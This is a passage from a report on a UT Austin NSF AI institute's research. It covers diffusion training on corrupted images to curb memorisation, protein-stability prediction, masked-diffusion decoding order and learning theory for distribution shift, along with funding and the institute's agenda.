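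To test for copying, the researchers fine-tuned DeepFloyd IF, an openly available image generator, on 3,000 photographs of celebrities. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often produced near-identical copies of the photographs. When they instead fine-tuned it on the same photographs with 80% of the pixels deleted, the 10,000 generated faces they checked were much less similar to the training set, and they saw no near-copies.

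Training on images with missing pixels lowers the quality of the generated images. For models trained from scratch on celebrity faces, FID rose from 3.26 with intact images to 6.08 with 60% of the pixels missing, 11.19 with 80% and 25.53 with 90%. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose from 1.85 to 11.70 with only 20% missing. The method also does not strictly guarantee privacy, unlike the differential privacy in the institute's earlier work on robust averages.

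In *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) closed the theoretical gap for training images that are noisy rather than incomplete. Their method provably samples from the distribution of clean images. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL with this method reduced copying and kept quality competitive. They also found that diffusion models could restore some extremely corrupted images almost perfectly, which is further evidence that the models had memorised those images.

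A later method largely removes the trade-off on small data sets. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) observe in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* that a diffusion model settles a picture's overall composition while the noise is heavy and adds fine detail when little noise is left. They argue that only the second stage needs memorisation. Their method therefore trains on clean images at low noise and on noisy copies at high noise. It makes only one noisy copy of each image, before training begins, because a network that saw many could average the noise away.

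They compared it with ordinary training and with the 2023 method on a set of faces. Each cell gives FID, followed by the share of generated images that they counted as exact copies:

| Training method | 300 images | 1,000 images | 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.21; 47.9% | 12.26; 33.9% | 6.42; 0.5% |
| Missing pixels (2023) | 23.40; 30.3% | 15.73; 10.1% | 7.44; 0.4% |
| Clean and noisy images (2025) | 15.05; 29.9% | 11.30; 7.5% | 6.46; 0.4% |

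With 1,000 faces, copying fell by more than three quarters and the pictures got slightly better. With 3,000, there was little copying to prevent. With 300, three in ten pictures were copies even in the best result, so a hospital with a few hundred scans could not safely publish such a model. Shah and colleagues say that the method has no privacy guarantee and that they lack a complete analysis of it.

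By 2026 the technique had spread beyond pictures, and its purpose had widened from avoiding copies to making use of poor data. *ADG* (2025) adapts it to repair corrupted records for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from logs of past behaviour. *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (October 2026) extends it to discrete data. Generative AI helped develop the paper's theorems and proofs and run its experiments.

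### Predicting which mutations stabilise a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Engineers change a protein by replacing one amino acid with another, and there are $20 \times 19 = 380$ possible kinds of replacement. Most replacements make the protein less stable, meaning more likely to unfold. The rare replacements that make it more stable are valuable in drugs and industrial enzymes, partly because a stable protein can tolerate further changes that improve its function.

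Existing programs were poor at finding stabilising amino acid replacements. Diaz, Gong and colleagues (2024) noted in *Stability Oracle* that the accuracies reported for these programs, often 75 to 80%, came mostly from recognising destabilising replacements. Other researchers found that only about 20% of the replacements predicted to be stabilising actually were. The training data were one cause, since more than 70% of the measured replacements were destabilising, many experiments had tried only one amino acid, alanine, and similar proteins appeared in both training and test sets.

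The group addresses the shortage of data with a basic fact of thermodynamics. The energy that separates a folded protein from its unfolded form depends only on the protein, not on the replacements that led to it. Chemists describe the effect of a replacement by $\Delta\Delta G$, the change in this energy, so two measurements can be used to calculate a third without another experiment.

Diaz and colleagues illustrate this with a protein that has tryptophan at position 43. Experimenters had measured what happens when leucine replaces it and when arginine does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the change to leucine has a $\Delta\Delta G$ of 1.0 kilocalories per mole and the change to arginine 2.5, where positive values mean less stable. Then

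$$\Delta\Delta G_{\text{leucine}\to\text{arginine}} = 2.5 - 1.0 = 1.5,$$

and the reverse replacement has a value of $-1.5$, so it stabilises the protein. Nobody had to make either change in the laboratory. In general, $n$ measurements at one position yield $n(n-1)$ derived ones, half in each direction, which also corrects the shortage of stabilising examples. From 116,641 measurements the group derived about two million, covering all 380 kinds of replacement evenly.

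The derived values contain no new experimental information, and subtracting one measurement from another combines the errors of both. They are useful because they show the network the comparisons an engineer cares about, between two amino acids that both differ from the natural one. Most of the measurements also come from very small proteins of 40 to 72 amino acids, and the experimenters inferred stability from how well each protein resisted digestion by enzymes.

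Stability Oracle uses the atoms around a position in a protein, with the amino acid at that position removed, to predict the effect of replacing any amino acid there with any other. It needs only one structure of the protein, while earlier programs that work from a protein's shape needed a separate computed structure for each replacement, or 5,700 for a protein of 300 amino acids.

To test Stability Oracle fairly, Diaz and colleagues kept the training and test proteins less than 30% similar in sequence. They report that it outperformed every earlier method. It also beat a second model they built from amino-acid sequences alone, which had 548 times as many parameters.

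The test set consists of earlier laboratory measurements, which is weaker evidence than making new proteins based on the model's predictions. Diaz's earlier model, MutCompute, has the stronger kind of evidence, since researchers used it to guide the design of a plastic-degrading enzyme that UT Austin announced in 2022. For the newer tools, Klivans and colleagues listed projects on a tuberculosis test, two human enzymes relevant to breast and colon cancer, and viral proteins for vaccines. They described these as work in progress and gave no results.

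Other groups now treat Stability Oracle as a standard of comparison. *A systematic evaluation of the language-of-viral-escape model using multiple machine learning frameworks* (2025) used it as one of several models in a study of how viruses evade immunity. *HERMES* (Visani, Galvin and colleagues, January 2026) matched its accuracy using the same training and test sets, but without the derived data. HERMES gives each amino acid a score at each position and predicts the effect of a replacement as the difference between the two amino acids' scores, so the subtraction rule holds automatically.

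### A master's degree for $10,000

The online degree promised in 2020 became UT Austin's Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence, and institute members helped develop its courses. Klivans and colleagues put the price at about $10,000, while comparable specialised degrees could cost $100,000. Most students would study part-time and keep their jobs.

The university expected eventually to have more than 2,500 students enrolled and more than 700 graduating each year. Its online degrees in computer science and data science already had over 3,000 students between them, which gave the forecast some support. Applications opened in June 2023, and more than 2,900 people applied for the first intake, though not all of them necessarily enrolled. NSF later wrote that the programme "can train thousands of AI professionals", which describes its capacity. UT Austin gave no student numbers when it described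 the degree again in 2025.

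## The renewed agenda and its idea of safety (mid-2025 to December 2026)

NSF announced on 29 July 2025 that it would fund the institute for another five years, again with $20 million. In the same round, it renewed two other institutes from 2020, one on AI in classrooms and one on designing molecules, and created two new ones. Capital One and Intel helped fund the round. The institute's new award, number 2505865, runs from October 2025 to September 2030. NSF had committed the first $6.5 million by September 2025, according to HigherGov.

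The institute has grown beyond its four founding members. UT Austin News' *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability to Support Breakthroughs* (2025) lists seven more: Stanford, the Santa Fe Institute, Caltech, Boston College, UC Berkeley, UCLA, and the University of Nevada, Reno.

The two award abstracts, as copied by Grantome and HigherGov, differ in almost every line:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
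|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Advances in machine perception | Tools and theory for generative AI |
| First thrust | Algorithms for deep learning | Algorithms and optimisation for generative models |
| Second thrust | Learning with dynamic data | A mathematical theory of foundation models |
| Third thrust | Exploiting structure in data | Diffusion |
| Fourth thrust | Optimising real-world objectives | Robustness and safety through distribution shift |
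| Applied projects | Video, imaging, navigation | Medical imaging, generative biology, theorem-proving |
| Education | Online master's, undergraduate research, high schools | Online master's, high schools |
| More women in AI | A stated aim | Absent |
| Open-source AI | Absent | "A particular emphasis" |

The thrusts don't correspond row by row. Work on changing data has moved to the thrust on distribution shift. The diffusion thrust continues the work on structure in data, including inverse problems and the effort to stop models from memorising their training images. The thrust on the theory of foundation models is largely new and covers how to adapt a large model to a new field with as little extra data and computing as possible. The 2020 thrust on real-world objectives has no successor. Neither the abstract nor the announcements explain why video, navigation and the aim behind Project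 40×24 are gone.

### The order in which a model fills in blanks

Under its first thrust, the institute aims to improve methods for training large models and for running them afterwards. One example is a paper on masked diffusion models from February 2025, a few months before the renewal. Most language models write from left to right, predicting each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model trains on text with randomly chosen tokens hidden, and learns to predict them from the tokens still visible. It can then generate text from scratch, filling in the tokens in any order.

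Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, asked whether this freedom is worth the added difficulty in training. For a text of $L$ tokens, a left-to-right model learns $L$ kinds of prediction, while a masked model learns on the order of $L\,2^L$, many of them harder. For example, a sequence might first give a colour for each country on a map and then state, for pairs of countries, whether their colours differ. Predicting it from left to right is easy, because the colours are random and each later statement follows from two of them. If the colours and most of the statements are hidden, the model has to work out a colouring from the few statements that remain. Kim and colleagues proved that, if a conjecture from statistical physics holds, no fast algorithm can do this at some levels of masking. On ordinary text, too, models trained in a random order fitted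 the data worse than left-to-right ones.

Their remedy changes only how the trained model is used. It fills in the blanks it is surest about first, and so avoids many of the hard problems. The obvious measure of sureness is the probability of the model's favourite answer, but this can mislead. In a Sudoku, a cell where 3 has a probability of 50% and 7 has 49% would come before a cell where 5 has 45% and no other digit exceeds 10%. Kim and colleagues therefore ranked cells by the gap between the two most probable answers. The table gives the share of puzzles solved:

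| Method | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% | 76.9% |
| Masked, highest probability first | 18.51% | 9.44% | 98.5% |
| Masked, widest gap first | 89.49% | 49.88% | 98.3% |
| Left-to-right training | 9.73% | not reported | 80.31% |
| Trained with a solving order | 87.18% | 32.57% | 91.17% |

Zebra puzzles are logic puzzles like "Who owns the zebra?" For each kind of puzzle, the first three rows use the same trained network, so the improvement comes from the solving order alone. The networks in the last two rows had 42 million parameters, compared with 6 million for the masked Sudoku model, and the last was trained with a suitable solving order for every training puzzle.

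The harder Sudokus need techniques absent from training, so they are a small test of distribution shift. The best rule still outperformed the others, but it solved barely half of these puzzles.

The paper was one of six to win an outstanding paper award at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) (Kempner Institute, 2025). Its evidence is strongest for puzzles, where some blanks are much easier to fill than others. The matter is unsettled for language. *The Flexibility Trap*, named an outstanding paper at ICML a year later, is about "rethinking the value of arbitrary order" in diffusion language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*).

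### A learner that may decline

The safety thrust draws on theory that the institute's researchers began developing in 2023. Suppose hospital A has scans with diagnoses, hospital B has scans without them, and B wants to know whether a classifier trained at A will work on its own patients. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) cites models for skin cancer and pneumonia that failed to generalise in this way. Older theory bounds the error at B by the error at A plus a distance between the distributions of the two hospitals' data. All known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time, even for very simple classifiers.

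They avoided the problem by letting the learner decline. Write $D$ for the distribution of the training inputs, $D'$ for that of the new inputs, $f$ for the correct rule and $\hat f$ for the classifier the learner returns. The learner sees labelled examples from $D$ and unlabelled ones from $D'$, and must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- If it returns a classifier, then $\Pr_{x\sim D'}[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)]\le\epsilon$.
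- If $D'=D$, it returns one.

Without the second condition, a learner could decline every time and never be wrong. When $D'$ differs from $D$ only harmlessly, the learner may decline or not. The guarantee needs no assumption about $D'$, which matters because nobody knows in advance what hospital B's patients will be like.

The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of a few features. The learner computes these averages on the new data and declines if any is far from its value under $D$. Otherwise it fits a low-degree polynomial to the labelled data and classifies each new case by the polynomial's sign.

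In a toy case, each symptom is $+1$ if a patient has it and $-1$ if not. At hospital A, half the patients have a cough, half have a fever, and the two are independent. At hospital B, each symptom is just as common, but the two always occur together. Each symptom averages 0 at both hospitals, but their product averages 0 at A and 1 at B, so the learner declines.

Matching moments are enough when two low-degree polynomials enclose the correct rule closely. Suppose that $p_{\text{down}}(x)\le f(x)\le p_{\text{up}}(x)$ for every possible input, and that

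$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(p_{\text{up}}(x)-p_{\text{down}}(x))^2\big]$$

is small. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the gap is small on the new data as well, and the two polynomials confine $f$ there even though nobody has seen a label. The squared difference between the fitted polynomial and $p_{\text{down}}$ carries over for the same reason. The fitted polynomial therefore stays close to $f$ on the new data.

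How well this works depends on the classifier and on $D$. Klivans and colleagues assumed that the training inputs follow a bell curve or similarly well-behaved distribution, or are strings of independent fair coin flips. Under coin flips, decision trees with $s$ leaves and $d$ features take time $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$. A halfspace, which splits the data with one flat boundary, takes polynomial time if the boundary passes through the centre of the data. For general halfspaces with imperfect labels, the time is about $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$. An error $\epsilon$ of 10% would mean an exponent of around 100, ignoring constants, which is far too slow to be practical. With perfect labels, they reduced the exponent to the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, partly by locating the boundary very precisely and checking that few new cases fall in the narrow zone that is still uncertain. They also proved that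 for some kinds of rule, certifying a classifier under shift takes far longer than ordinary learning.

A further assumption is that the same rule $f$ labels both hospitals' scans. If no classifier of the chosen type fits both, the error guarantee rises in proportion to

$$\lambda=\min_{f}\big(\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f)\big),$$

and they proved that no method can avoid this dependence.

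### What the extensions added

In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) moved from classifiers to networks that predict a number. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their spread. The algorithm can in principle handle deeper networks, but for the most general type its running time grows exponentially with the width of the first layer and even faster with depth, so it is far from practical for any commercial model.

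Declining a whole hospital is also crude if only a few of its patients are unusual. In an older model, PQ learning, the learner may decline individual cases instead. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that the two abilities are equivalent when nothing is assumed about the training data. A learner that declines a data set has detected some difference between the old and new inputs. They turned this difference into a weak test for single cases and used it to divide the inputs into regions, until the learner accepted a region or the inputs in it were nearly all old or nearly all new. The final classifier declines cases in regions where almost all the inputs are new.

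Theorists had already shown that PQ learning of halfspaces without assumptions is at least as hard as a problem widely believed to be intractable. Because of the equivalence, certifying a whole data set is at least as hard as that problem too. Fast algorithms therefore need assumptions about the training data, unless the learner gets extra help. In the 2026 paper, Klivans and colleagues showed that a learner can handle halfspaces without those assumptions if, before it sees the new data, it can ask for the labels of cases it chooses.

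With assumptions, case-by-case refusal has become much faster. The algorithm in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) first trains a classifier and then examines the cases the classifier labels "yes". If some polynomial of the features is much larger on the new cases in this group than on the training cases, the algorithm declines the new cases where the polynomial is largest and searches again. It treats the "no" cases in the same way. This method closely resembles the filter from robust statistics in the institute's first agenda. For rules made of $s$ alternatives, such as "fever and cough, or rash without fever", it cut the running time from roughly $d^{\sqrt s}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$ when the features behave like coin flips.

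The usual guarantee was also looser than necessary. If the best classifier of the chosen type is wrong on 5% of cases and the data doesn't shift, $\lambda$ is 10%, and the guarantee adds the training error again, for a bound of 15%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed the extra term, which lowers the bound to 10%. A learner generally can't estimate the remaining term, $\lambda$, without labels from the new data.

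### From a guarantee to trust

In 2019 NSF had made "Trustworthy AI" and "Foundations of Machine Learning" separate themes, and neither of the institute's abstracts contains the word "trustworthy". The university's headline for the renewal used the phrase "accuracy and reliability". The word "trustworthy" entered the institute's agenda through research on distribution shift. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues opened their 2025 paper by calling generalisation to unknown data a critical challenge in trustworthy machine learning. By April 2026, when a talk by Klivans was released, the institute was also using the word to argue for its work in public. UC San Diego's summary of the talk, *Learning Beyond the Data*, defines trustworthy machine learning by whether models still work when real-world data change, and names robustness and safety as Klivans's core priorities. NSF's "Trustworthy AI"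 theme had also covered privacy, bias, explanations and governance.

Within this narrower meaning, the argument is good. A high score on hospital A's scans is weak evidence that a model will be accurate on hospital B's. A certificate settles that question before any doctor acts on a prediction, and it requires only unlabelled scans from B. A refusal is also useful, because B then knows that it should collect some diagnoses first. The institute's paper *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) calls distribution shift a major barrier to deploying AI, especially in health and the biosciences.

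Critics can object that the theorems cover classifiers far simpler than those hospitals use. The theorems also assume inputs distributed like coin flips or draws from a bell curve, which pixels in a scan are not. The award also promises safety for generative models, but every theorem above concerns a label or number with one right answer. A chatbot can answer a question about a diagnosis in many acceptable ways, so there is no obvious $f$ to compare its answer with.

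Tests on inputs alone also cannot detect a change in the right answers. If B's doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the scans look the same but the old classifier becomes wrong. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measures this problem in systems that answer only when confident. After a 5% shift of this kind, recalibration with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but the system answered only about half as many queries. After a 10% shift, it declined every query.

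A more basic problem is that low error is not always desirable. A hiring model that reproduces past managers' choices with 1% error could be fully certified as accurate and still repeat their prejudices. Accuracy also makes a model more useful for fraud. The 2020 agenda included a research thrust on objectives, but the 2025 abstract does not. In this respect, the institute's plan for safety has narrowed, even though its language about safety has become stronger.

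The best reply is that accuracy on new data is only one part of trust, but an essential one. A model with the right objective still harms patients if it fails on them. Exact theorems also show where the remaining risk lies. The term $\lambda$ represents what hospital B can learn only from labels, and the hardness results give developers reason to stop looking for a fast method that needs neither assumptions nor extra labels. This defence is convincing for a diagnostic classifier, but for large generative models it is still mostly a research plan, because someone first has to define what counts as an error.

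### Open models

The institute also addresses trust through openness. Its 2025 abstract particularly emphasizes open-sourcing AI to provide transparent models for many fields. Klivans told UT Austin News that machine learning "is often proprietary and hard to use", and that the institute was committed to open-source development so that everyone could apply its models and algorithms. OpenCLIP and DataComp are some evidence of that commitment.

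Openness also matters to the safety thrust because the moment test compares new data with the training data. To run the test on a purchased model, hospital B needs the developer to share the training data or at least their moments. Otherwise, B has to send its scans to the developer. Published weights alone would not help, and the abstract mentions transparent models but does not commit to publishing training data. It also does not discuss misuse, which is harder to control once anyone can download a model.

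### Theorem-proving after the autumn of 2026

The project on AI for theorem-proving has few public results so far. IFML's news page lists none, but this is weak evidence because in December 2026 the page's newest entry was from August 2025. There is related work on the same campus, though the shared location does not make it the institute's work. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Vellum* describes an open-source framework, led by the UT Austin computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri, in which language models plan a proof and pass the steps to several theorem provers.

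Meanwhile, commercial laboratories moved very quickly in theoretical computer science, Klivans's own field. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported these results in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) and *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). All the proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

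A university project with a share of $20 million over five years is unlikely to compete with this on difficulty, and it no longer needs to show that AI can prove research-level theorems. It could still build open tools that mathematicians can run without a company's permission, and it could work on proofs in its own subject, machine learning theory. The 2026 ICML tutorial *Proving Theorems with Lean and Machine Learning* taught researchers to write machine-checked proofs in that field, because unchecked proofs by AI agents may hide subtle errors.

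Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. Much of the institute's progress on distribution shift has come from choosing what to prove. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan avoided the intractable distances used in older theory by allowing the learner to decline, and Stavropoulos tightened the guarantee in 2026 with a new definition of error. If AI systems do more of the proving, choosing definitions will be a larger share of what the institute's theorists contribute.
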